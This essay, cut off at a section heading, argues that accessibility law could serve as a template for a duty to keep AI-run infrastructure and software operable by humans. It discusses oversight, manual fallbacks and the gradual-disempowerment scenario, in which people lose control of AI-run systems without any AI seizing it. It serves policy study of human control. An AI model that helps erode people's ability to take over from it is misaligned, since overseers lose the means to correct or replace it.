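# Accessibility Law as a Template for Keeping AI-Run Infrastructure Operable by Humans

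## How machines are becoming the main users of software and infrastructure

Accessibility laws require the owners of buildings, vehicles and websites to make them usable by disabled people. A similar law could require the owners of power grids, waterworks and important software to keep controls that people can use, even where artificial intelligence (AI) runs these systems day to day. Nobody seems to have made the full case for such an "operability duty", though people have defended each part of it. The idea responds to a shift from human to machine operators. Companies increasingly design software for other software to use, and AI agents (programs that choose their own steps toward a goal) now do work that people used to do by clicking through screens.

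### Interfaces for people and interfaces for programs

An interface is the part of a system that takes commands from outside and returns results. A car's interface is its steering wheel, pedals and dashboard. A bank's website has a graphical user interface (GUI) made of forms and buttons. Programs don't need these, because one program can send another a line of text in an agreed format and read the line that comes back. An application programming interface (API) defines which requests a service accepts, what data each must contain and what the service returns. Both people and programs can use the older command-line interface (CLI), which takes typed commands.

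According to the business software company Salesforce, service workers using its product spent 25 years handling customer complaints by opening a console, clicking into the customer's case and updating its status by hand. A program can make the same change through an API by sending the case number and the new status, without loading a page for anyone to look at. An API used this way is a machine-to-machine interface, a channel through which one program reads data from another or sends it commands, with no screen or controls meant for a person.

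APIs have existed for decades, but a programmer usually had to study each one and write code for it in advance. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, lets a language model use a service without most of that work. The service's owner runs a program called an MCP server, which offers a list of "tools". The owner has to decide which actions an agent can perform, what to call them, what data they accept and what they return. Birman's *Interfaces in the Age of AI* calls this a serious design challenge. The agent's software fetches the list and shows it to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the data, the server carries out the request, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. Related standards are also emerging. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) describes MCP's framework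 for authorising agents, and also Agent2Agent, a Google protocol through which agents from different vendors can find one another and coordinate.

An agent can manage without any of this machinery by inspecting an ordinary web page, guessing what the controls mean and operating a browser as a person would. Salkever (2026), in *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface*, writes that this works "remarkably well until it does not", because a button moves or a label changes. Salkever was writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP and so has an interest in the alternative. Agents' use of human screens also benefits people, because it gives the owner of a service a reason to keep those screens working for both kinds of user, but a separate channel for machines removes that reason.

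### Headless software

Programmers call software headless when other programs can use all its functions without going through its screens. The best-known recent example is Headless 360 from Salesforce, which sells the systems in which many companies keep their customer records. Salesforce launched it on 15 April 2026 (PPC Land, *Salesforce Headless 360 kills the browser and opens everything to AI agents*) and announced that everything on its platform was now available as an API, an MCP tool or a CLI command. The platform has more than 60 MCP tools, 220 commands and 4,000 APIs (Salesforce, 2026). The APIs already existed, so the main novelty is the layer that lets an agent find and combine those functions without a programmer having planned the combination.

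Removing the screen also removes any checks that exist only there. A form can stop a user from saving a record with a missing field, but that check doesn't apply to an agent that bypasses the form. Salesforce therefore tells developers to enforce all their rules in the underlying data system rather than relying on the screen for some of them.

The technology writer Matt Webb expects many more services to go the same way, including public ones such as passport applications. Willison (2026), in *Headless everything for personal AI*, quotes Webb's reasons: people get a better experience from a personal AI than from using services directly, and the AI works faster and more dependably through a headless service than by using a mouse in a GUI. The claim about speed and dependability fits what Salkever says about moving buttons, but Webb mostly asserts that people will prefer the experience, which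 is a prediction. Willison also quotes the programmer Brandur Leach, who offers a commercial reason: when products are similar, customers may choose the one their agent can use.

Other companies made similar changes at about the same time. Zhong (2026), in *Maybe We Should Stop Investing in GUI-Centric Software Companies*, lists Google Workspace, Atlassian and Obsidian among those that announced command-line or MCP access early in the year. Zhong, an investment director at the venture fund ZhenFund, also calls agents a user base ten times larger than humans, but this is part of an argument about where to invest and not a count. Software companies clearly expect machines to become their main users. It is harder to say how much of the use already comes from machines, and the share surely varies a great deal between products.

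### The layers of an industrial control system

Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and transport. Engineers commonly divide it into layers using the Purdue Model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, give examples of AI in each layer in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The waterworks in the table below is only an illustration.

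| Layer | In a waterworks | AI uses in the CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | A gauge measures the water in a tank and a pump refills it | The devices produce data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | A small industrial computer starts the pump when the level drops | Lightweight models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | An operator watches the pumps on a screen and can override the controller | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
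| 3: site-wide supervision | Central systems store past readings and support the whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Staff handle billing, purchasing and planning | Agents and language models improve business processes; AI analyses plant data |

Machines have long been the main users of the bottom two levels, where a controller reads its gauge and starts its pump without human involvement. This automation is uncontroversial. People come in at level 2, through the operator's screen, or human-machine interface. Human control therefore depends on whether AI advises the person at that screen or starts sending commands itself.

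According to CISA and its partner agencies, AI's role is mostly advisory. Predictive models typically work in levels 0 to 3, while large language models stay in the business layers, sometimes using data exported from the plant. But equipment makers are building AI into their devices, some of which may need an internet connection to function, and the agencies expect "intelligent devices" with AI capabilities for engineering and modifying control. They recommend that owners limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and ensure that any process using AI can fall back to traditional automation or manual operation. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

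Plant owners are free to ignore this advice. It is also a year old, and its examples mix established uses with potential ones, so it cannot show how many plants have gone further. The evidence that AI agents are taking over from human operators is much thinner for infrastructure than for office software.

### Adding a machine interface and removing the human one

An owner can add an interface for machines while keeping the human interface, or can remove the human interface. People often confuse these two changes, but they have very different consequences.

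Nearly all the changes described so far add interfaces for machines without removing those for people. Salesforce still sells its applications for people alongside Headless 360, and PPC Land writes that the browser is no longer the *mandatory* interface. Some of the new standards even bring screens back. Salkever describes MCP Apps, which lets a service show an interactive display inside the agent's window for choices that people make more easily by eye. The investor Tunguz goes further in *Plastic User Interfaces* and argues that headless systems "enable many user interfaces", with AI drawing each one as someone needs it. If only an AI can produce a screen, though, people will not have it when the AI fails.

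Removals of human interfaces are rarer, but some are documented. HMRC, the British tax authority, ran a web service where small companies could file their accounts and tax returns. HMRC's *Filing company accounts and tax returns* (2025) explains that the service closed on 31 March 2026. Companies now have to use commercial software, and may send a paper tax return only if they have a reasonable excuse or want to file in Welsh. HMRC's *Closure of the service to file your company accounts and tax return* says that the service did not meet modern digital standards or recent changes in company law, and that the market for commercial software had matured since 2011. AI was not among the official reasons, so an owner can evidently drop a human interface for ordinary reasons of upkeep. The removal was partial, because a person can still prepare the return on the commercial product's screens. The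 state withdrew its own human interface and left people to get one from a private supplier.

The other case is Tesla's driverless Cybercab, a small number of which began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry the same day. Its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), records that the cars lack permanently attached conventional controls such as a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and estimates that there are 1,000 of them. Here automation is the reason the controls were removed, and a passenger has no conventional way to drive the car.

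The same regulator is trying to change the rules that assume a driver, and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system will drive. Part of the reasoning, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is that the pedal could be a hazard, because a passenger might press it by accident and override the automation. The changes were still not final on 3 December 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), although Tesla had by then extended the service to Dallas.

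Driverless cars can still have a steering wheel and pedals. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in cars with both, according to Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*.

A tax form and a taxi are too few examples to establish a trend, and neither shows an owner removing the controls from a power station. People may be more likely to lose the ability to operate such systems through neglect. Salesforce's *The Future UI of AI Is All Around You* predicts that screens will become places where people supervise work done by agents. It acknowledges that the menus that taught new employees what software could do, and the shared screens that let a team look at the same information, may become harder to find. Applications a company has already bought may turn into "plumbing nobody opens". This is a forecast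 from a company that is selling the change. A system is human-operable if an available, trained person can observe, understand and direct it in time without relying on the AI that normally runs it. If the forecast comes true, a system could keep all its screens and still not meet that definition.

### The worry about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear. They argue that it weakens as AI replaces human work, and that firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. Companies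 that profit from automation can then use their wealth to influence the governments that might have restrained them. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities, but the technology would have to keep advancing, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The argument applies only indirectly to control panels. Keeping a waterworks operable by people would not restore anyone's wages or votes, but it would leave them able to run the waterworks if they decided to take it back.

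### The main accessibility laws

Legislators have already dealt with systems designed for only some of their users. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 prohibits discrimination against disabled people in the United States and requires employers, public bodies, transport operators and businesses open to the public to make their premises and services accessible. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their electronic and information technology accessible to disabled employees and members of the public. The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive adopted in 2019 and in application since June 2025, sets requirements for certain products and services, including computers, ticket machines, consumer banking and online shops. Most digital accessibility laws take their technical requirements from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG),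 a set of testable criteria from the World Wide Web Consortium. For example, one criterion requires that a person be able to use a page's functions with only a keyboard.

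## What it means for a system to be operable by humans

Anyone can check whether a web page meets the WCAG keyboard criterion by trying to use it without a mouse. A duty to keep systems human-operable would need a test nearly as simple. To count as "human-operable", a system must meet all five conditions in the definition.

### The five conditions

Suppose an AI normally decides when the pumps of a waterworks run. An operator who takes over must be able to see the state of the system, such as how full the tank is and which pumps are on. She must understand it well enough to suspect the pump or the gauge if the level keeps rising after a pump has supposedly stopped. She also needs a switch or valve that actually changes where the water goes. She must be able to do all this before the tank overflows, even if the AI is switched off, broken or giving bad orders.

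Without the AI, people can run a system by hand or with traditional automation. CISA and its partner agencies recommend either as a fallback, and either would be enough here. A simple controller that starts a pump at low water does the same thing every time, so the operator can predict it. The fallback can't depend on the AI, either to run the pumps or to tell the operator what they are doing.

The nearest official notion seems to be "controllability", as defined in the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). A system is controllable if it can present its state to a controller, and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. But the controller may be an authorised human "or another external agent", so an AI supervised by another AI could be controllable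 even if no person can operate it. ISO also wants control to be transferred within reasonable limits of time and complexity, but it treats these mainly as quantities to estimate and sets no general deadline.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from the person, who needs four things to oversee an AI effectively: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The first two roughly match acting, seeing and understanding. The other two concern whether the overseer is alert and willing. A definition of an operable system can leave those out, but the owner of a waterworks still has to consider them. None of the four requires the person to manage without the AI. That makes sense for oversight, where the job is to catch the mistakes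 of a system that is still running, but someone who has to replace the AI also needs to be able to work without it.

### Enough time

The time condition can be put as a formula:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time before harm*

All of these times run from the moment something goes wrong, which may be well before an alarm sounds. Analysts of nuclear accidents do almost the same calculation. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* calculates the margin by taking the time before the reactor reaches "an undesired end state" and subtracting the delay until operators receive a warning, the time they need to diagnose the problem and the time they need to carry out the response.

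The numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. The reservoir has a surface of 500 square metres and takes in 200 cubic metres an hour more than it gives out, so the water rises 40 centimetres an hour. The AI should stop the pump when the water is 60 centimetres below the rim. One night it doesn't, which leaves 90 minutes before the reservoir overflows. The other device is a protection relay, which monitors the current in a power line and trips a circuit breaker to cut off the line when there is a short circuit. In this example, serious damage begins a fifth of a second after the short circuit starts.

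| | Filling reservoir | Protection relay |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 10 minutes, for an alarm to reach the operator | 0.3 seconds |
| Time to decide | 15 minutes, to compare a second gauge | 1 second |
| Time to act | 30 minutes, to drive to the pump house and stop the pump | 0.5 seconds |
| Total | 55 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
| Time before harm | 90 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Result | Passes, with 35 minutes to spare | Fails: a person is nine times too slow |

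Better training would not make a person fast enough to do the relay's job. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive slam on a factory robot's stop button as a real decision, but a reflex saves only the time spent deciding. In this example, noticing and acting still take 0.8 seconds. A law requiring people to be able to perform every function themselves would therefore rule out ordinary relays, which need no AI.

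People can still set the limits within which a relay acts, such as the current at which it cuts off the line. They can also switch modes, for example by taking the relay out of service for repairs after shutting down the line. People usually have minutes or days to make these decisions, so the decisions can meet the time condition even though the relay's own function can't. For functions this fast, people can operate the system only by setting limits and switching modes, and legislators would have to write an operability duty accordingly. The duty would still matter, because if an AI readjusted the relay's limits every hour, people would need to be able to see the current settings and restore the old ones.

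By the standard that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets for nuclear plants, some of the reservoir's spare 35 minutes would be part of the requirement. The NRC has criteria for the actions that plant staff take by hand, outside the main control room, to shut down a reactor safely after a fire. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that staff can diagnose the problem and finish the job in the time available. To call the action reliable, the plant must also show that there is extra time for whatever the demonstration left out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke or a slower crew.

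The formula also assumes that somebody notices a problem. At Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water up to a hilltop reservoir, the reservoir overflowed even though the operators had working pump controls. According to *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), one pump shut down automatically at 4:39 on the morning of 14 December 2005. A remote operator stopped the other manually at 5:15, just before its automatic cut-off, when the gauges showed the water more than three feet below the lowest point of the wall. The gauges were reading about four feet too low, and water was already going over the top. The dam broke, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

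The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) attributes the false readings to the pipes holding the gauges, which had come loose. The power company discovered this in October and lowered the cut-off point by two feet to compensate, but that wasn't enough. Two backup sensors could also stop the pumps, but they sat higher than the lowest part of the wall, and after a software change both had to get wet before the pumps would stop. The operators had the time and the ability to act, but they couldn't see the true water level, so they didn't know they had a decision to make.

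Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people, when hackers got into the controls of a water tank in January 2024. A resident called the city to report the overflow, according to The Star's *Tiny Texas city repels Russia-tied hackers eyeing water system* (2024). The tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before staff took the hacked machine offline and switched to manual operation, the city manager told CNN in a story carried by ABC17 News. The staff could run the tank without its usual software, but they noticed the problem too late to prevent the overflow. In nearby Hale Center, the city manager said that staff "unplugged" the system and ran it by hand, and Fortune (2024) reports that the attempted hack failed.

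These were failures of gauges and security, with no reported AI involvement. But an AI could make problems even harder to notice. CISA and its partners warn that where AI directly influences the controls, problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them".

### Who needs to operate the system

The person in the definition is a trained staff member, but members of the public and officials may also need controls, and they need different ones.

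Members of the public use a service without running it, and nobody trains them, so their part of the system has to work for people with ordinary knowledge. A water company's customer, for example, has to be able to turn on a tap, report a leak and dispute a bill. Staff need to operate the pumps and valves, and an owner can fairly expect them to have spent months learning how. Officials, such as a drinking-water inspector, need records they can understand and the authority to order a change. They seldom need to turn a valve themselves, as long as someone on the staff can do it when they order it.

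A system can serve one of these groups and fail another. When HMRC closed its filing service, small companies, which count here as members of the public, lost a state-run filing screen. A taxi company might have the opposite problem, with an app that any passenger can use and a dispatch system that none of its employees could run if the AI went down. If a law required only that systems be "human-operable", without specifying by whom, the taxi company could cite its app as evidence that it complied.

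The staff may also be changing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes experts moving from doing a task to overseeing an AI that does it. It distinguishes domain experts, who know the work, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Either might spot a bad pumping schedule, but probably only the domain expert could run the pumps for a week. An owner who replaced all the domain experts with oversight experts might improve supervision of the AI but lose the ability to operate without it.

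### How human operability differs from related ideas

Accessibility concerns which people can use a system, and human operability concerns whether anyone can run it without the AI. A ticket machine with excellent speech output is accessible, but if its AI fails and staff can't sell tickets another way, the service isn't human-operable. A hand valve at the top of a ladder may be human-operable but is inaccessible to someone in a wheelchair. Inaccessible controls can also prevent human operation. If the only trained operator on duty has a disability and can't use the controls, no available person can run the system.

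In the CISA guidance, *explainability* means making clear why an AI reached a particular decision, while *transparency* refers to how the AI system works as a whole. An operator mainly needs to understand the water and the pumps. Even a flawless account of why the AI started pump 3 doesn't let her control the pump if she has no switch for it, and if she has the switch, she can run the pump competently without knowing the AI's reasons. Explanations help most when she takes over from the AI and has to judge whether an odd arrangement of valves is a mistake or a precaution. Even then their value is uncertain, since CISA and its partners call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology.

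Human approval of an AI's decisions is easy to mistake for control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role they leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take control directly. An approver has an even more limited role. At a waterworks, for example, an approver could reject every schedule the AI proposed but have no way to fill the tank.

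Approval can also be weaker than it looks. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. Faas and colleagues gave the experts in their workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Effective oversight takes more than a signature, but it doesn't mean people can run the service without the AI.

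A *right to speak to a human* gives a customer access to a person, who may have nothing to consult except the same AI that turned the customer down. The right can still be valuable, because a person may notice that the case is unusual, but it does not make the staff any more able to run the service themselves.

### Some harder cases

A power plant with a complete set of working manual controls is not human-operable if its last trained operator retired two years ago and nobody available understands it. The NRC criteria likewise call for written procedures, training, enough staff, and periodic demonstrations that people can still do the job, as well as reachable, working equipment. An owner can make a plant inoperable by humans by not replacing operators who leave, or by letting their skills fade while the AI does the work.

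If the retired operator lives two hours away and has agreed to come when called, her journey counts toward the time to act in the formula. Two hours would be acceptable for a reservoir that takes a day to overflow, but too long for the one in the table.

A control panel that runs on the same software as the AI is harder to judge, because on most days it meets every condition an inspector could observe. The operator can read the screen and stop the pumps from it, but if the software crashes, she loses the panel along with the AI. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup. The fault doesn't have to be in software. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables for both safety equipment and its backup because the two sets were too close together.

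An inspector could switch off the AI and check whether the panel still works. This test would catch a panel that gets its readings from the AI, but not one that only shares a server or network with it, because the server and network keep running after an orderly shutdown of the AI. Yet no backup is independent of everything. Two control rooms in the same town, for example, can lose power in the same storm. A workable duty would have to name the failures that the human controls must survive, as American nuclear rules do for fire.

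The last case is a system that people can stop but can't run. A stop button gives them one action, but only if it works. Sterz and colleagues call a broken one a "pseudo-option", because the person only seems to have a choice. Whether a working button is enough depends on what happens after someone presses it. A stopped factory robot is usually safe, and the factory loses some output. If a waterworks stops, the town will run out of water once the tanks are empty, so the operators would soon have to restart the AI they had just decided not to trust. Neither system is fully human-operable, since stopping something is only a small part of directing it. Legislators could still reasonably accept a stop button for the robot but require more of the waterworks.

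## The argument from accessibility law

The argument for an operability duty can be reconstructed as six premises:

1. If the law leaves them alone, builders will neglect human controls once machines are the main users.
2. Design shuts people out of a system, so the right remedy is a duty on those who build it.
3. Legislators can write the duty as a testable rule with workable exemptions.
4. Somebody can enforce it.
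5. Builders can afford it if they plan for human controls from the start.
6. People who have working controls can use them to oversee the system.

The law is unnecessary if builders would keep human controls anyway, and it may be aimed at the wrong problem if design isn't what shuts people out. Accessibility law has a long record on drafting, enforcement and cost, but that record has little bearing on the last premise, which depends on how well people supervise machines. Some parts of this argument have appeared together before in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), which proposes regulating user interfaces as a way to govern AI agents and lists the ADA among its references.

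### Would builders neglect human controls?

Some designers already advise builders to put machines first. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, expects people to stop visiting websites and leave that to their agents, so in *Hello AI Agents* he tells designers to focus on "designing for agents, not humans". *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that interfaces made for people hold back research on web agents and introduce safety risks, and calls for interfaces designed for agents. According to *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), designers of human interfaces aim mainly for usability, while designers of agent interfaces aim for reliability. Design teams have limited time, so work on the agent interface leaves less for the human one, even though none of this advice requires anyone to remove it.

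The history of the web suggests that builders neglect users they consider marginal. For decades, WCAG has included guidance on making pages work with screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. Yet *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* (Zong and Elavsky, 2026) cites a 2026 study that found accessibility flaws in over 95% of the million most popular sites. Nielsen, writing on UX Tigers, says that 25 years of advice about tidy page code had a "modest effect", and that businesses will finally follow it because agents may bring them a hundred times as much business as disabled users do. The hundredfold figure is a guess, and the experiment discussed in the article covered only one prototype shop and three AI models. But if Nielsen is right about the motive, builders look after the users who bring in the money, and those users may no longer be people at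 a screen once agents place most of the orders.

There is also evidence that builders can serve both people and AI agents. *Affora* (2026) presents a design system in which agents act through structured tools while a shared screen shows people what has changed, what has failed and what they can still reverse. Its evaluation tested machine readers and not people, so nobody yet knows how well a person could follow the work on such a screen. *The end of the interface?*, by the British digital accessibility charity AbilityNet, predicts that conversational AI and ordinary websites will coexist for a long time, because companies still complete transactions and meet their legal obligations through their sites and apps. If so, the neglect of interfaces for people would be gradual, and legislators would have time to anticipate it.

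Infrastructure is different, because the owner of a waterworks has its own reasons to want a backup. But the owner bears only part of the loss from not having one. Suppose, using invented figures, that manual controls and a crew trained to use them cost $200,000 a year. Once in 20 years the AI fails, and without the controls the failure costs the owner $1 million and the town another $10 million. On average, the controls prevent $50,000 a year in losses to the owner, and $550,000 a year in losses to the owner and the town together. An owner that considers only its own losses will drop the controls, even though they are worth almost three times what they cost.

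So the first premise is plausible for websites and office software, where builders have neglected a group of users before and designers are now recommending a change of priorities. For infrastructure, the premise rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because the documented cases of human controls being removed involve a tax form and a taxi.

### The social model of disability

The idea that design excludes people comes from the disability movement. In November 1975 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organisation of disabled people, met the Disability Alliance, a federation that campaigned for better disability incomes. Their *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) records UPIAS's position that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". UPIAS distinguished *impairment*, such as legs that don't work, from *disability*, the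 exclusion that society adds to it. A wheelchair user can't enter a town hall that has only steps. If the town builds a ramp, she can enter with the same impairment.

People now call this the social model of disability and usually contrast it with the medical model, which attributes a disabled person's disadvantages to her body and so tends to favour treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*, hardly anyone defends the medical model explicitly, but doctors and philosophers often adopt parts of it without noticing.

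The encyclopedia separates two strands within the social model. On the minority-group view, disabled people suffer discrimination much as racial minorities do, and the remedy is civil rights law. On the human-variation view, the problem is a mismatch between people's bodies and minds and the surroundings others have built, and the remedy is to rebuild the surroundings. An operability duty fits only the human-variation view, because an engineer who designs a pumping station without a control panel has built something that doesn't match what people can see, reach and follow, but she has no prejudice against them.

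Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that the law should make her add a panel. Samaha (2007), in *What Good Is the Social Model of Disability?*, argues that the social model explains what causes a disadvantage but has "essentially no policy implications". Samaha gives the example of American banknotes, which blind people can't readily tell apart. In 2006 a federal court held that this violated the Rehabilitation Act. The government could print notes of different sizes or speed up the development of portable devices that read them aloud. The design of the notes causes the disadvantage whichever remedy the government chooses. To choose one, people need a view about equality, cost or liberty, which the social model doesn't supply.

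The waterworks has several possible remedies too. Legislators could require a panel, pay for a regional emergency crew, or make the owner liable for all the damage a failure causes. In the invented example, full liability would raise the owner's average loss to $550,000 a year, and the owner would keep the controls without a law requiring them. Full liability is therefore a serious alternative to an operability duty, but a small utility could go bankrupt long before it had paid the town $10 million, and compensation arrives after people have gone without water. These are good reasons to prefer a duty that applies in advance, but they are ordinary arguments for safety regulation and don't depend on the social model.

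Critics of the model also deny that society is the only cause of disability. Shakespeare and Watson (2001), in *The social model of disability*, object to its treatment of impairment and to the sharp line it draws between impairment and disability. A person in constant pain would still be in pain in a perfectly designed city. Human operability has similar limits. Redesign cannot make a person as fast as a protection relay, or make up for an owner's failure to replace a retired operator. A duty that applied only to the builder would not cover that failure.

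The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Design is one of several reasons people can't operate a system, along with staffing, training and the limits of human speed. A duty is justified where the choices of builders *and owners* expose other people to losses they can't avoid, and where liability after the event wouldn't be enough.

### Universal design

The social model blames buildings and products but includes no guidance on how to make better ones. Ron Mace, an American architect who founded a research centre on accessible housing at North Carolina State University in 1989, promoted universal design. This means making things from the start so that as many people as possible can use them without adaptation. Mace was one of the ten contributors to *The Principles of Universal Design* (Connell, Jones and colleagues, 1997), which sets out seven principles with guidelines for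 each. The examples in the last column apply the principles to the waterworks.

| Principle | Some of the guidelines | Possible example in a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable use | Give all users the same means of use, or an equivalent one | A disabled operator works at the same panel as everyone else |
| Flexibility in use | Offer a choice of methods and adapt to the user's pace | The operator can stop a pump from the screen or at the pump |
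| Simple and intuitive use | Remove needless complexity and match what users expect | The screen shows the pumps in the order in which they stand |
| Perceptible information | Present essential information in more than one form | An alarm sounds, flashes and names the tank |
| Tolerance for error | Warn of hazards and provide fail-safe features | A pump stops if its gauge goes silent |
| Low physical effort | Keep the necessary force reasonable and limit repetition | One person can turn the emergency valve |
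| Size and space for approach and use | Let seated and standing users see and reach everything | The stop button is within reach of a chair |

Most of the principles of universal design would make sense to anyone who designs control rooms. One guideline, under tolerance for error, is to discourage unconscious action in tasks that need vigilance, which is good advice for any screen where a person approves an AI's proposals all day. But universal design is meant for things people can use whatever their experience, such as doors and ticket machines. A waterworks doesn't have to be usable by untrained people, so an operability duty could assume months of training. The principles are also guidance for designers, not law, and an inspector would struggle to decide whether a designer had eliminated "unnecessary complexity".

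Accessibility law's most useful contribution to the argument may be its preference for a shared means of use over a separate one for disabled people. If a town hall puts its wheelchair entrance at the back, staff can forget to unlock it. An emergency panel in a locked room could be neglected in the same way. If operators use the same controls for routine work and emergencies, they will at least know whether the controls work.

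### The curb-cut effect

A curb cut is the small ramp that joins a pavement to the street. It is the movement's favourite example of design that helps more people than it was meant for, and much of its history took place in Berkeley, California. Ed Roberts, whom polio had paralysed below the neck at 14, began studying there in 1962 and lived in the campus hospital because no dormitory could hold his iron lung. Other disabled students joined him, and they formed a group called the Rolling Quads. For years Roberts had depended on an attendant to push his wheelchair. A powered chair let him go out without one, but it couldn't climb a six-inch curb.

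According to 99% Invisible's *Curb Cuts*, the group and its friends went to the city council in 1971 and insisted on curb cuts at every corner. On 28 September the council voted unanimously to build them at fifteen corners immediately and to make the streets of the main commercial areas passable for disabled people. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Curb Cut Effect*, Michael Pachovas describes pouring a ramp with friends and being threatened with arrest. Eric Dibner, who worked as an attendant for disabled students, told 99% Invisible that activists used a bag or two of concrete on a few corners, and that the better-known story, in which they went out at night with sledgehammers and built the ramps themselves, was "a little bit exaggerated". Kalamazoo, Michigan, had ramps before Berkeley did, having cut some into its curbs in the 1940s after a veteran complained on behalf of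 other disabled veterans.

Once cities had built the ramps, parents with pushchairs, workers with carts and travellers with suitcases all used them. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review cites a study at a shopping mall in Sarasota, Florida, in which nine out of ten pedestrians with nothing to push or carry went out of their way to use a ramp. The article calls this the curb-cut effect and finds it in seat belts, cycle lanes and college grants for veterans. These are hand-picked successes, so they don't show how often help for one group helps everybody. As a reader commented under the 99% Invisible article, the ramps also created a need for tactile paving, because a blind person with a cane can no longer feel where the pavement ends.

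The human controls required by an operability duty might also be useful on days when the AI works. An engineer could test a repaired pump by hand, a trainee could learn what the valves do, and an inspector could check the AI's settings without relying on the AI to report them. Each use would offset some of the owner's costs and help keep the equipment in working order. Nobody seems to have measured these benefits, and they are probably smaller than those of a ramp that many people use every day.

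### Where the comparison may break

Accessibility is a civil right. The preamble of the ADA, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, calls disabled people "a discrete and insular minority", a phrase American courts had used for racial minorities. A wheelchair user facing a flight of steps is an identifiable person excluded today, and her claim to a ramp doesn't depend on the ramp paying for itself. A missing hand valve wrongs nobody in particular until the AI fails, and then it harms the whole town. Operability is mostly a safeguard, so its advocates have to show that it prevents enough harm to justify its cost, and that spending the same money on better pipes wouldn't prevent more.

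This also affects political support. The Rolling Quads knew which corners needed curb ramps and could fill a council meeting. Water customers have little reason to attend a meeting about a valve they have never seen. Control-room staff might take up the cause, though owners could answer that the staff were only protecting their jobs.

Disabled people use ramps, lifts and screen readers every day, while a waterworks may need its manual controls once in ten years. If a contractor blocks a ramp, someone who needs it complains the same day. A handwheel can rust solid for years without anyone noticing, and the people who knew how to turn it may forget or leave. If regulators relied on complaints, they would therefore learn of most violations during an emergency. An operability duty would need regular drills, like those at American nuclear plants.

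The hardest difference to deal with is that AI systems keep changing. Curbs are about as high as they were in 1971, so a ramp built then would still work. But a control panel that suits an AI running ten pumps could be useless a few years later, when the AI adjusts a thousand valves and buys electricity by the minute. If the law required people to match the AI's performance, they would fall further behind every year and the duty would become impossible to meet.

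Legislators could instead tie the duty to what people can do, by requiring that staff be able to provide a basic service, such as safe water at adequate pressure, without the AI, even if inefficiently. That requirement would stay the same as the AI improved. But the better the AI became, the more a town would lose by switching to the basic service, and the longer staff would hesitate to switch. Engineers might also build a network so intricate that only an AI could keep it in balance. To prevent that, the law would have to limit the network's design, which demands far more of an owner than installing a ramp or a panel.

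### The objection that the argument borrows someone else's cause

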